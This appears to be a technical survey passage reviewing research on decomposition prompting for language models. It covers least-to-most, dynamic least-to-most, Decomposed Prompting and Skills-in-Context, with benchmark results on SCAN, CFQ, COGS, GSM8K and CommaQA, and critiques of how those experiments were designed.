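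Later results show how much a model's success depends on the particular subquestions. *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which a language model wrote three sets of subquestions for each of 7,400 GSM8K training problems. All three sets led to the right answer for just over half of the problems, none did for 18%, and only some did for the remaining 27%. Better subquestions might have led to the right answer for many of that 27%, although a model's answers also vary even when the subquestions stay the same.

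The hand-written decompositions show that planning was a bottleneck, but they overstate what the model could do once it had a plan. A fairer test would have people write the decompositions without knowing the answer, allow them one attempt per problem, and forbid subquestions that name an operation. GSM8K also has a version with subquestions. Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022), in *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, explain that people wrote the solution steps and GPT-3 wrote a question for each one. Because these questions were written from a known solution, they can give away as much as hand-written ones.

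### Two problems in a chain

A model that lacks only a good plan should succeed when a problem is already divided into parts. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this with compositional GSM, a set of 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems in which the answer to the first problem replaces a number in the second.

In the first problem, for example, there are 27 unicorns. A third of them (9) live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those (6) are female, so *X* = 6. In the second problem, Peter's locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's. Peter's locker is *X* cubic inches, so Zack's is 24 and Timothy's is 48. The prompt includes instructions to solve the first problem and then use *X* in the second, so the model does not have to divide the task into steps itself.

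Hosseini and colleagues compared each model's score on the pairs with the score one would expect from its performance on single problems:

reasoning gap = *S*(pairs) − *S*₁ × *S*₂.

Here *S*₁ is accuracy on the first problems alone, and *S*₂ is accuracy on the second problems with the number already filled in. A model that solves 90% of each should solve about 81% of the pairs. Most models solved fewer pairs than expected, and the gap was 2 to 12 times as large for cheaper models as for more expensive ones from the same families. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, solved more than 80% of a set of high-school competition problems but fewer than 60% of these pairs.

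Most models did about equally well when a number in a single problem changed, so memorization of GSM8K was not the whole cause. Some models made more mistakes on the first problem when a second one followed it, often by overlooking a word such as "each". Many also failed the second problem after solving the first correctly. An unrelated first problem did little harm, so the models struggled mainly when they had to use the first answer to solve the second problem.

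These findings weaken the claim that knowing how a problem splits into parts is as good as having the solution. The expected score, *S*₁ × *S*₂, is roughly what a model would achieve if a script sent it the first question, put its answer into the second, and sent that in a new call. A negative gap is therefore an indirect estimate of what the model loses by handling both problems in one output. Hosseini and colleagues did not test least-to-most prompting, which might not recover all of this loss because it keeps the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. They found that writing the solution as a program, with one function for each problem, usually improved accuracy on the pairs, especially for small models. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

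### Newer models and their exemplars

Frontier models had reached about 95% on GSM8K by early 2025, which left little room for any prompting method to improve the score. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), Cheng, Pan and colleagues tested whether exemplars still helped. They compared a bare instruction to reason step by step with several ways of choosing exemplars, including Fu and colleagues' rule of picking those with the most steps. For strong models such as Qwen2.5-72B, exemplars generally gave no improvement. Fu and colleagues' rule occasionally added about 0.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

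Cheng and colleagues also found that some earlier comparisons had made exemplars look better than they were. Common scoring programs took the last number in an output as the answer. With no exemplar to copy, models often put the answer in a special box, which the programs could misread. Once they corrected the scoring, most of the apparent benefit of exemplars disappeared. Zhou and colleagues' one-exemplar comparison may have a small bias of the same kind, since they describe an extra call to obtain the final answer only for the least-to-most procedure.

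In another test, Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in the exemplars with "XXX". Qwen2.5-72B did about as well as before, so it probably made little use of the worked solutions. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B, and very small recent ones, gained considerably from intact exemplars. Code-davinci-002 resembles the older models in this respect, since well-chosen exemplars raised its GSM8K score by more than seven points.

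## Turning sentences into formal queries

An English sentence that must be translated into a formal query is harder to decompose than a SCAN command but easier than a math word problem. SCAN commands are easy to take apart, while a math word problem may need a plan that its wording does not reveal. The grammar of an English sentence determines how its parts fit together, but the model has to work out the grammar first.

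Kim and Linzen (2020) point out in *COGS* that SCAN covers too little of English to test whether a model that has seen a verb in the active voice can interpret it in the passive. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) count only 38 rules in SCAN, compared with the 443 they used to generate their own dataset, CFQ.

### CFQ and compound divergence

CFQ, short for Compositional Freebase Questions, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people and companies behind them. Each comes with a query in SPARQL, a language for searching databases of facts, here one called Freebase. Placeholders such as M0 stand for names. "Was M0 a screenwriter", for example, becomes

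`SELECT count(*) WHERE { M0 a ns:film.writer }`

which counts the facts that match, so any result above zero means yes.

A program built every question from rules, so Keysers and colleagues know exactly which pieces each one contains. They call the basic pieces atoms and the combinations compounds. If a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a fair test of composition would be "Who produced Inception?", because it has the same atoms in a new compound.

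A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split applies this idea to the whole dataset. The atoms are about equally common in training and test, but the compounds are as different as possible. If compound *k* has frequency *p*ₖ in training and *q*ₖ in the test, then

compound divergence = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ^0.1 *q*ₖ^0.9.

The divergence is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when no compound occurs in both training and test. Because the exponent on *p*ₖ is small, a compound that is rare in training still counts as largely familiar. If a test consisted of one compound that made up 1% of training, the divergence would be 1 − 0.01^0.1, or about 0.37. With equal exponents, which the researchers use for atoms, it would be 0.90.

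CFQ has three MCD splits, each with a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of 0.02. SCAN's length split has a compound divergence of only 0.44. Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network on about 96,000 questions. All three scored above 97% on a random split but averaged only 15% to 19% on the MCD splits. Across many splits, compound divergence accounted for more than 80% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for at most 22%.

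### COGS

COGS asks for the meaning of a sentence in a logical notation. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)`

The numbers are word positions, the asterisk marks "the", the agent is the eater, and the theme is what gets eaten. In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, but the test includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is an object.

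The dataset has 24,155 training examples and 21,000 test sentences, 1,000 for each of 21 kinds of generalization. Eighteen kinds put a known word into a familiar structure, and the other three need a new structure. In one of these, phrases like "on the table" modify subjects, although in training they modify only objects. In the other two, clauses or phrases are nested 3 to 12 levels deep, although the training examples have at most two levels. Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds and 16% to 35% on the generalization test.

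### Why the SCAN prompt would not carry over

Most models did badly on these tasks with simple few-shot prompting. Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, gave models from four families up to ten exemplars from CFQ or SCAN. They chose the exemplars so that, as far as possible, every word of the question and every symbol of the correct answer appeared in at least one exemplar. Only OpenAI's Codex models scored above 1% on either dataset.

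Also in 2022, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues extended least-to-most prompting to both datasets in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*. They identified three obstacles, the first being that English sentences are harder to split than SCAN commands. The second is that the knowledge needed for translation does not fit into one prompt, since CFQ uses more than 50 types and relations and COGS uses hundreds of verbs. The third is that the translation of a phrase can depend on its context. In one CFQ question, "a art director" (the dataset does not use "an") means someone who art-directed a particular film, while in another it only states a profession. A model therefore cannot translate the phrases separately and join the results, a method that works for SCAN.

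### Dynamic least-to-most prompting

Drozdov and colleagues call their method dynamic least-to-most prompting, because each question gets its own exemplars. It has four steps:

1. Parse the sentence. A series of prompts has the model mark the noun phrases, subordinate clauses and verb phrases, label the words, and reduce each verb to its basic form. A short program assembles the answers into a tree of phrases.
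2. Fetch exemplars. A program compares this tree with those of solved training examples in a pool. It looks for examples with a similar overall shape, and for others that contain the same words in similar surroundings.
3. List the subproblems. The program turns the tree into a series of complete questions, starting with a simple version of the original and adding phrases.
4. Solve them in order. The model translates each question with the exemplars and its earlier answers in view.

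Drozdov and colleagues illustrate this with a question that asks which film editor was influenced by both a cinematographer who wrote M3, M4, and M5 and the editor of M1. The model first marks the noun phrases, and replacing them with placeholders gives "Which N1 was influenced by N2 that wrote N3 and influenced by N4". The model then marks "N2 that wrote N3" as one unit, which establishes that M1's editor influenced the film editor, not the cinematographer.

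The program fetches 24 exemplars for this question. Some, such as "Was a Dutch film editor M0", supply a word. Others, such as "Who was influenced by M1 and influenced by a person that edited M2", supply a structure. The model then works through the following questions, where `?x0` is the person to be found and `?x1` and `?x2` are other people.

| Question | Conditions in the model's query |
|---|---|
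| Which film editor was influenced by a cinematographer | `?x0 a film_editor`, `?x0 influenced_by ?x1`, `?x1 a cinematographer` |
| … a cinematographer that wrote M3 | The same, plus `?x1 wrote M3` |
| … that wrote M3 and M5 | The same, plus `?x1 wrote M5` |
| … that wrote M3, M4, and M5 | The same, plus `?x1 wrote M4` |
| Which film editor was influenced by M1's editor | `?x0 a film_editor`, `?x0 influenced_by ?x1`, `?x1 edited M1` |
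| The whole question | All of the above, with the cinematographer renamed `?x2` |

The model answers the simplest question twice, once with an explanation and once as a plain query, so the example takes seven solving calls. When a question only extends the previous one, the program includes a note on what to add. In the last call, the model can't just copy both earlier answers, because they use `?x1` for different people and one of the variables has to be renamed.

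### Accuracy on CFQ and COGS

Drozdov and colleagues used code-davinci-002, the same model as Zhou and colleagues. For each CFQ split, they randomly drew a pool of 1,000 training examples. For each question, they gave the model between 4 and 35 examples from this pool, along with 12 fixed exemplars. They compared their method with systems trained on all 95,743 examples.

| Method | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 | Average |
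|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, a Google language model | 65.0% | 41.0% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| T5-3B, trained on an intermediate form of the queries | 88.4% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| LeAR, a specialized parser | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Dynamic least-to-most prompting | 94.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.0% |

On COGS, the pool had 89 examples. The method scored 99.2%, compared with 97.7% for LeAR, 89.8% for the small T5-base model, and 99.5% for T5-base with additional generated training examples. The 99.2% was measured after a program added missing brackets at the end of answers. Without this correction, the score was 97.8%.

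The comparison with other prompts used 500 questions from MCD1. For standard and chain-of-thought prompting, Drozdov and colleagues picked 15 exemplars that shared words with the question, and wrote out the steps in up to five of them. They also gave these two methods an advantage by generating 16 answers to each question and taking the most common one.

| Prompting method | One answer | Most common of 16 |
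|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Chain-of-thought | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Dynamic least-to-most | 94.4% | Not needed |

Least-to-most prompting beats chain-of-thought prompting by 19 points when each gives one answer, and by 7 points when chain-of-thought prompting gives 16 answers. Both leads are too large to be due to chance, but far smaller than the lead of more than 80 points on SCAN. Unlike on SCAN, chain-of-thought prompting also beats standard prompting here, probably because its exemplars now suit the question. Neither comparison uses equal computation, because dynamic least-to-most prompting makes many calls to produce one answer. It was still more than twice as fast as generating 16 chain-of-thought answers.

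### What each component added

Drozdov and colleagues also tested their method on 100 validation questions, adding its components one at a time, and categorized the errors. This comes closer than any other least-to-most experiment to separating the possible causes of the gain.

| Version | Accuracy | Type errors | List errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars chosen by parse tree | 55% | 24 | 11 | 6 |
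| + brackets showing the parse | 67% | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| + subproblems solved in order | 83% | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| + fixed exemplars with explanations | 99% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The errors listed for the 55% version add up to 41, not 45.)

Solving subproblems in order raised accuracy by 16 points, mostly by eliminating what the table calls list errors, which occur when a question combines several lists. One such question asks whether M2's editor, director, star, art director and cinematographer produced, directed and edited M0 and M1. The correct query needs 11 conditions, but the model wrote nine. It left out that the person edited and directed M2, perhaps because it had already written "edited" and "directed" for the other two films. On SCAN, the same model dropped one of two multipliers when it had to translate a long phrase at once. Building the answer in stages fixed both errors.

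The final 16 points are weaker evidence about composition. Nearly all came from eliminating type errors, and in the two printed examples of these errors, the model's only mistake was to add or leave out a statement that someone is a person. Such a mistake would hardly change the query's results, but it counts as wrong because scoring requires an exact match. The explained exemplars seem mainly to have taught the model when CFQ includes such statements.

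A component might also have contributed more or less if it had been added earlier or later. Choosing exemplars by parse tree may do little by itself. The 55% is lower than the 69.8% that standard prompting reached with exemplars chosen for shared words, although the two figures come from different sets of questions.

### How much people built in

The method uses about 1% of the training data, but people put a great deal of work into the prompts. The CFQ parsing prompts contain about 200 exemplars, compared with 8 for splitting SCAN commands. Drozdov and colleagues also did the following:

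- They renamed 52 of the database's properties, turning `ns:film.film_art_director.films_art_directed` into `art_directed`. They say this took about an hour.
- They wrote the program that matches trees, and rules that put equivalent queries into a standard form before scoring. T5-base scored within one or two points of its published results with the same preparation, so this did not make the task easier for trained models.
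- They picked the COGS pool by hand to cover every verb that can appear without an object. COGS treats the subject of "A chicken danced" as an agent but that of "A girl floated" as a theme, and a model has no sure way to guess which label the dataset uses.

Three of the eight researchers, Schärli among them, had also helped to create CFQ, so they knew its grammar from the inside.

The COGS parsing prompts go further, because they contain structures deliberately left out of the training data. One exemplar has 12 nested "that" clauses, the most in any test sentence, while training sentences have at most two. Several attach phrases to subjects, as in "The chicken on a box needed to eat", and one has "the hedgehog" as an object. These exemplars show only how to divide a sentence, not its logical form, and the translated exemplars in the pool do come from the training data. But the three structural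 tests in COGS are meant to measure whether a system can handle such sentences without having seen their structure, which the prompts had already shown. The eight decomposition exemplars for SCAN revealed structure in the same way.

The model's general knowledge of English also makes the COGS score harder to interpret. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that pretrained models do much worse on such tests when unfamiliar strings replace the test words, while models trained from scratch do not. *ReCOGS* (2023) shows that the format of the answers can also greatly affect scores. Drozdov and colleagues used a simpler notation without numbered variables, but that alone does not solve the task. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) reports that earlier models using this notation scored above 95% on new uses of words but only 10% on new structures.

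Drozdov and colleagues describe their approach as generic, and the same four steps worked on two quite different notations. But they had to write new parsing prompts and choose the exemplars differently for COGS, and someone would have to do the same for each new kind of sentence. The result shows that code-davinci-002 could carry out every step of a parse that experts had designed, but not that it could have designed the parse itself.

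### Questions built from known parts

A 2025 benchmark tests more directly whether models that know the parts of a question can interpret the whole. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, generated questions about facts in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. One of their examples combines two simpler questions:

- Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?
- Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?

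The combined question asks who is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and is also a parent of Malia Obama. The largest questions link nine such facts. Schmidt and colleagues made three datasets of 2,803 questions each. The training questions contain up to 75% of the facts in a full question in the easy dataset, 50% in the medium one and 25% in the hard one. Every individual fact and every way of joining facts appears in training, so only the size of the combination is new.

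The researchers ran each query and scored its results against the correct ones using F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when a query returns wrong results or misses right ones. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and three smaller models. The table shows the best test scores.

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the task) | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
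| Few-shot prompting, solved parts supplied | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning, solved parts supplied | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The few-shot scores in the first row are weak evidence about composition. In the hard dataset, the best few-shot model scored only 0.51 on questions about a single fact, so it often failed on the individual parts. Fine-tuning is a better test, since GPT-4o-mini then scored at least 0.92 on the training questions of every dataset. Its test score still fell to 0.09 when the test questions were much larger than the training questions.

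In the last two rows, which are the most relevant to least-to-most prompting, the model received up to ten smaller questions with their correct queries. Together these covered every part of the new question, but no score exceeded 0.57. Providing solved subproblems was not enough when the model had to combine them all in one step. Dynamic least-to-most prompting makes each step smaller, because most questions add only one phrase to an answer the model has just written. Schmidt and colleagues did not test such a sequence, so the CompoST results don't show whether it would have helped.

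They conclude that language models struggle to interpret questions compositionally. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, all non-reasoning models from 2024, but does not show how the strongest models of 2026 perform.

### Rewarding the whole answer

The training method might also affect generalization. Fine-tuning normally teaches a model to reproduce the correct output one token at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested whether models generalize better when training rewards only the complete answer. They started with fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote eight answers for each training input, and training then made the correct ones more likely.

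| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, + reinforcement | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, + reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length split | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, length split | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| CFQ, average of MCD splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

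(GeoQuery is a small set of questions about geography, such as "What states border Texas?")

Reinforcement learning helped on every test, but most of the gains were small. A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for the right pieces and structure, did about as well overall as the simpler one. Its largest advantage was on SCAN's length split, where it brought Llama to 23.4%.

Much of the gain seems to come from choosing better among answers that the models could already produce. In a separate test on the length split, Fu and Liu found that the fine-tuned model solved 11.0% of commands on one attempt and 23.8% in at least one of ten attempts. After reinforcement learning with the more detailed reward, the figures were 23.9% and 24.4%. Reinforcement learning had made the correct answer the model's usual one without extending the range of commands it could solve. That range is only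 slightly larger than the share of test commands (19.8%) that don't contain the pattern missing from SCAN's training set.

SCAN is an easy test only for some methods. The trained models did far better on CFQ, despite its much larger grammar, than on SCAN's length split. For code-davinci-002 with a least-to-most prompt, SCAN was slightly easier than CFQ. This is probably because the trained models had to infer the missing pattern, whereas the prompt supplied it.

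### Structures that remain hard

Because 18 of the 21 tests in COGS involve only new uses of words, a system can score well overall and still fail on new structures. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the word tests as little more than filling in fixed templates. A successor called SLOG adds 17 structural tests, which include questions and relative clauses, as in "the cake that Emma ate", neither of which occurs in the training data. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) describes SLOG as the standard test of generalization to new structures.

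*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) reports a score of 70.8% for AM-Parser, which had done best on both COGS and SLOG. In AM-Parser, a neural network labels each word, and hand-written rules then combine the labels. Dynamic least-to-most prompting would be difficult to apply to SLOG for a different reason. Parsing prompts that included relative clauses would show the model the structures that the test withholds, but without such clauses in the prompts, the model would have to work out for itself how to divide the sentence.

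## One detailed prompt against several separate ones

The experiments by Zhou and colleagues don't show whether the model needed separate calls, and two other papers reach opposite conclusions. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives each kind of subtask its own prompt and calls, and reports that one prompt containing the same steps did worse. *Skills-in-Context* (Chen and colleagues) puts everything into one prompt, has the model write the whole solution in one call, and reports higher scores than methods that use several calls.

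### A prompt for each subtask

Decomposed Prompting works like a program that calls functions. Given a prompt called the decomposer, the model writes one question and names the subtask prompt to use for answering it. A script runs that prompt on the question, adds the answer to the decomposer's text and has the model write the next question.

Khot and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the last-letter task, in which the model takes the letter at a given position in each word and joins the letters with spaces. For "Herbert Alexander Simon" and position 4, the answer is "b x o". The model, text-davinci-002, was bad at finding a letter by its position, so they divided that step further. One prompt numbers the letters of a word, as in (H, 1), (e, 2), (r, 3), (b, 4), and another picks the letter with the right number.

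They compared this with a "rolled out" chain-of-thought prompt, which puts the same steps in one output, and with a least-to-most prompt that also numbers the letters. The exemplars used three words and the first, fourth or last letter. The tests used up to five words and the third letter, with 100 problems in each test set.

Decomposed Prompting stayed close to 100% accuracy at every length. The chain-of-thought prompts became less accurate as the number of words grew, even when they spelled out every step. Least-to-most prompting also scored lower, even though it makes separate calls too. Each of its solving calls still had to number the letters of a word, pick one and add it to the answer. Separate calls were therefore not enough, and the advantage seems to come from giving each small skill its own prompt.

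The number of exemplars is a possible confound. The printed version of Decomposed Prompting has 21 short exemplars across five prompts, while the rolled-out prompt has three long ones. But each long exemplar covers three words, so the rolled-out prompt demonstrates letter-picking nine times, compared with six in the separate prompt for that step. The separate prompts offer more variety, such as picking a word from a sentence, but fewer demonstrations of letter-picking, which caused most of the printed errors.

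A script also sent the same question once for each word. When Khot and colleagues had the model write out the question for each word instead, the scores were exactly the same.

The printed errors suggest why the single prompt did worse. In three of the failures the model picked wrong letters, four in all, and each time it took the fourth letter instead of the third. For "Sheila", it numbered the letters correctly and then gave "i" as the letter at position 3. Khot and colleagues do not comment on this pattern, but the questions in the exemplars often involve the fourth letter and never the third, so the model was probably copying them. One of the three failures came from Decomposed Prompting, so separate prompts made this mistake rarer but did not eliminate it.

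The improvement requires many more model calls. If each question and each answer takes one call, a five-word problem needs about 30 calls, compared with one for chain-of-thought prompting.

### Reversing a list

Khot and colleagues also had a model reverse lists of words. Their method splits a list in half, reverses each half and joins the results in the opposite order. Halves with four or more items go back to the same prompt, which splits them again. The exemplars had three to five items, and the test lists had up to ten.

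Khot and colleagues used the older davinci-001 for this test because text-davinci-002 could already do the task. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt did not generalize to longer lists at all, while the recursive method did much better. A single prompt that spelled out the splitting and joining also failed, and they attribute this to the prompt's length and complexity.

Another likely reason is that the exemplars in that single prompt split a list only once. A list of eight items has to be split into fours and then into twos, and no exemplar shows how to write one split inside another. With separate calls, the model never has to write a nested split, because each half arrives as a new problem that looks just like an exemplar. A single prompt with a nested example would have been a fairer comparison, though a longer prompt.

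Khot and colleagues also had the model set aside the first item, reverse the rest and put the first item at the end, much as least-to-most prompting adds one word at a time. This was more accurate than halving on longer lists. They say it needs many more calls, because the number of calls with halving grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But only the depth of the splitting grows that slowly, since both halves have to be reversed. A list of ten takes seven calls to the reversal prompt with halving and eight with the other method.

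### All the skills in one prompt

In a Skills-in-Context prompt, each step of a worked example names the basic skill it uses. The prompt for the last-letter task has two skills and two examples, one of which is shown here.

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Skill "words to list" | "apple, banana" becomes D = ['apple', 'banana'] |
| Skill "last letter" | "apple" gives e, and "banana" gives a |
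| Example, step 1 | Uses "words to list" to write D = ['apple', 'banana'] |
| Example, step 2 | Uses "last letter" on each word in turn, writing R = [e] and then R = [e, a] |
| Example, step 3 | Reads the answer, "e a", from R |

The list R holds the answer so far and grows by one letter at each step. The model therefore reuses earlier answers, as in least-to-most prompting, but within a single output. The next table gives Chen and colleagues' results for ChatGPT.

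| Prompting method | 4 words | 8 words | 12 words | 50 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 4 exemplars | 95% | 90% | 85% | 46% | 28% |
| Chain-of-thought, 4 exemplars | 97% | 92% | 85% | 62% | 56% |
| Least-to-most, 4 exemplars | 99% | 92% | 88% | 80% | 76% |
| Skills-in-Context, 2 exemplars | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the chain-of-thought score on twelve words as 72.5%, not 85%. It also reports the same pair of scores, 72.5% and 100%, for ChatGPT on SCAN, so one pair may be a copying mistake. The lead over chain-of-thought prompting on twelve-word lists is either 15 or 27.5 points.

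The least-to-most scores in this table fall too slowly as lists get longer to be explained by small independent errors alone. If each join had the same independent chance of error, a score of 88% on twelve words (11 joins) would imply about 32% (0.88⁹) on 100 words (99 joins), but the actual score was 76%. Some of the failures on short lists must have had another cause, perhaps the format of the answer.

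The answer in the prompt is "e a", with a space, which matters because a model that writes separate letters does not have to join them into a word-like string. That step caused most of the errors in the 2022 letter experiment. Chen and colleagues do not say how they scored spaces, and another version of the same example gives the answer as "ea". Their printed ChatGPT solution for a ten-word list ends with ten letters separated by spaces, so they presumably accepted that form. Khot and colleagues counted "leoie" as wrong when their problem asked for "l e o i e".

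The 12-point lead over least-to-most prompting on twelve words may therefore come partly from an easier output. Running a least-to-most prompt that also keeps its letters in a list would test this. Either way, the 100% shows that ChatGPT could handle 100 words in a single pass, so the task did not require separate calls, at least when the answer could stay in list form.

The prompt didn't need expert wording either, since ChatGPT still scored 100% on twelve words when it had written the list of skills itself from examples. But the model had to be good enough to follow the procedure. LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, scored only 36% on twelve words with the same kind of prompt, though this was better than its 25% with least-to-most prompting.

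The SCAN score would be the closest thing to the single-pass test missing from the 2022 experiments, since the printed example breaks "run and look twice" all the way down to single actions. However, the score's match with the letter scores is suspicious, and Chen and colleagues do not name the split they used. The word "around", which caused most of the difficulty for chain-of-thought prompting, also never appears in the printed parts of the prompt. The result fits the prediction that one detailed prompt would be enough, but supports it only weakly.

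### Arithmetic and the effect of naming skills

Chen and colleagues did not test least-to-most prompting on addition, multiplication or dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it. In the dynamic programming task, the model had to find the highest sum it could make from a list of numbers without using two adjacent numbers. The results below are again for ChatGPT.

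| Task | Size in exemplars | Size in test | Standard | Chain-of-thought | Skills-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2–3 digits | 7 digits | 83.5% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 2–3 digits | 5 digits | 0% | 2.0% | 48.5% |
| Dynamic programming | 4–5 numbers | 8 numbers | 0% | 55.5% | 92.0% |

The gains are large, but the Skills-in-Context prompts also contain a lot of information. The addition prompt lists the sum of every pair of single digits and shows how to carry. Algorithmic prompting is a better baseline because it also spells out a procedure in detail. It scored 90% on seven-digit addition and 0% on five-digit multiplication, so detail alone does not explain the whole gain.

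In Chen and colleagues' graph of GSM8K results, Skills-in-Context scores higher than least-to-most prompting. They report that chain-of-thought prompting scored 73% to 74% with ChatGPT, depending on the order of the exemplars, while Skills-in-Context scored about 87%. But the skills for GSM8K include rules about people's ages and rearranging equations, which help with such problems. Better exemplars had already raised ordinary chain-of-thought scores on this dataset, so part of this gain could also come from better content in the prompt.

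Chen and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, on dynamic programming with eight numbers. It gives a clearer idea of what helped.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skills-in-Context | 98% |
| Without the list of skills | 94% |
| Without the skill names in the worked steps | 82% |
| Chain-of-thought | 72% |

The paper attributes these scores to ChatGPT, but the first and last match its figures for GPT-4. Whichever model it was, every version used a single call, so the 26-point range comes entirely from the prompt's content. Removing the list of skills lowered the score by only 4 points, which could be partly chance, while removing the names from the steps lowered it by 16. Marking what each step was doing apparently mattered more than explaining the skills beforehand.

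Results on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fit this reading. About 24% of the skills that GPT-4 named in its solutions were not in the prompt. Once the examples had shown the model how to name a skill at each step, it could supply others it had learned in training, such as the angle bisector theorem.

### Steps that branch and recombine

Chen and colleagues argue that least-to-most prompting does not fit some problems because they are hard to break into a linear list of subproblems. Long multiplication requires multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other and then adding the products. In dynamic programming, a step may need two earlier answers, and later steps may reuse the same answer. Chen and colleagues therefore left least-to-most prompting out of the arithmetic tests.

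The argument is weaker than it sounds. Steps can branch and recombine and still be put in an order where each one comes after those it depends on. Least-to-most prompting keeps all the earlier answers in view, so a step can use any of them. For the dynamic programming task, if *a*ᵢ is the number at position *i* and *B*ᵢ is the best sum from that position to the end, then

*B*ᵢ = max(*B*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ₊₂, 0),

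where any *B* past the end of the list is 0.

Chen and colleagues' example uses the list 3, 2, 1, 5. The best sum is 5 for the last number alone, 5 for the last two, 7 for the last three (2 + 5) and 8 for the whole list (3 + 5). Least-to-most prompting needs subproblems like these four, which grow in size and build on earlier answers. Addition also fits, since a model can add the last two digits of each number, then the last three, and so on. Such prompts can be written for both tasks, though they might not work well.

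A better objection is that least-to-most prompting fixes its list of subquestions in advance. One question in CommaQA, a dataset about invented films and people, is what awards have gone to films produced by people born in 1910. The number of people and films involved is unknown until the model has answered the earlier subquestions. In Decomposed Prompting, the decomposer generates the next subquestion after those answers are available, and the script then runs it once for each name.

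Chen and colleagues also argue that using several stages spreads errors, because a mistake in one stage carries over to the next. But a single output has the same problem, because if the model writes a wrong letter in the running list R, that letter stays there for the rest of the solution. A single pass does keep the whole problem in the model's context at every step, whereas a subtask prompt may contain only the piece that the script sent.

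CommaQA allows a direct comparison of the two methods. Chen and colleagues ran Khot and colleagues' code on it. The table shows exact-match accuracy on questions that combine relations in new ways.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Decomposed Prompting | Skills-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8% | 40.4% | 52.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 38.2% | 66.6% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | 73.5% | 80.8% |

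The single prompt scored 7 to 12 points higher than the separate prompts with all three models. In one printed case, Decomposed Prompting made an early mistake that carried through to the end, while the single pass got the answer right. However, the examples in the Skills-in-Context prompt usually answer simple questions by quoting the relevant sentence from the passage before giving a name, while those in Khot and colleagues' prompts give only the name. Quoting may have prevented some early mistakes, and separate prompts could also include quotes. The comparison therefore shows that several calls are not always better than one, but not that using several calls makes the results worse.

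### Shorter contexts, tools and checks

Separate calls have practical advantages that may not show up in an accuracy comparison on small puzzles. For example, each prompt can leave out whatever its subtask does not need. On CommaQA, every chain-of-thought exemplar must include a passage, so Khot and colleagues had to shrink the dataset to fit four exemplars within GPT-3's input limit. Their decomposer needs no passages, which left room in the other prompts for more examples of answering questions.

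Models now accept much longer inputs, so fitting in the exemplars is less of a problem, but length can still cause mistakes. Chen and colleagues, whose method produces long solutions, examined 50 errors from each of four tasks and found that copying errors became more common as solutions grew longer.

Least-to-most prompting uses separate calls but gets little of this benefit, because each prompt includes every earlier question and answer, which makes the context long. For a list of 100 words, the last solving prompt would contain all the shorter sublists, from two words to 99, which add up to 4,949 words. Decomposed Prompting avoids this by giving each subtask only its own input.

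Separate steps can also use tools other than a language model. To find the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made, Khot and colleagues' system first searched Wikipedia for the manufacturer, Mack Rides, and then searched again for that company's country, Germany. On 300 questions from each of three datasets, searching once for each subquestion beat a single search with the whole question in every case but one. In that case, Codex, the family that includes code-davinci-002, did about equally well either way. No single prompt could have replaced the second search, because what to search for depended on the first answer.

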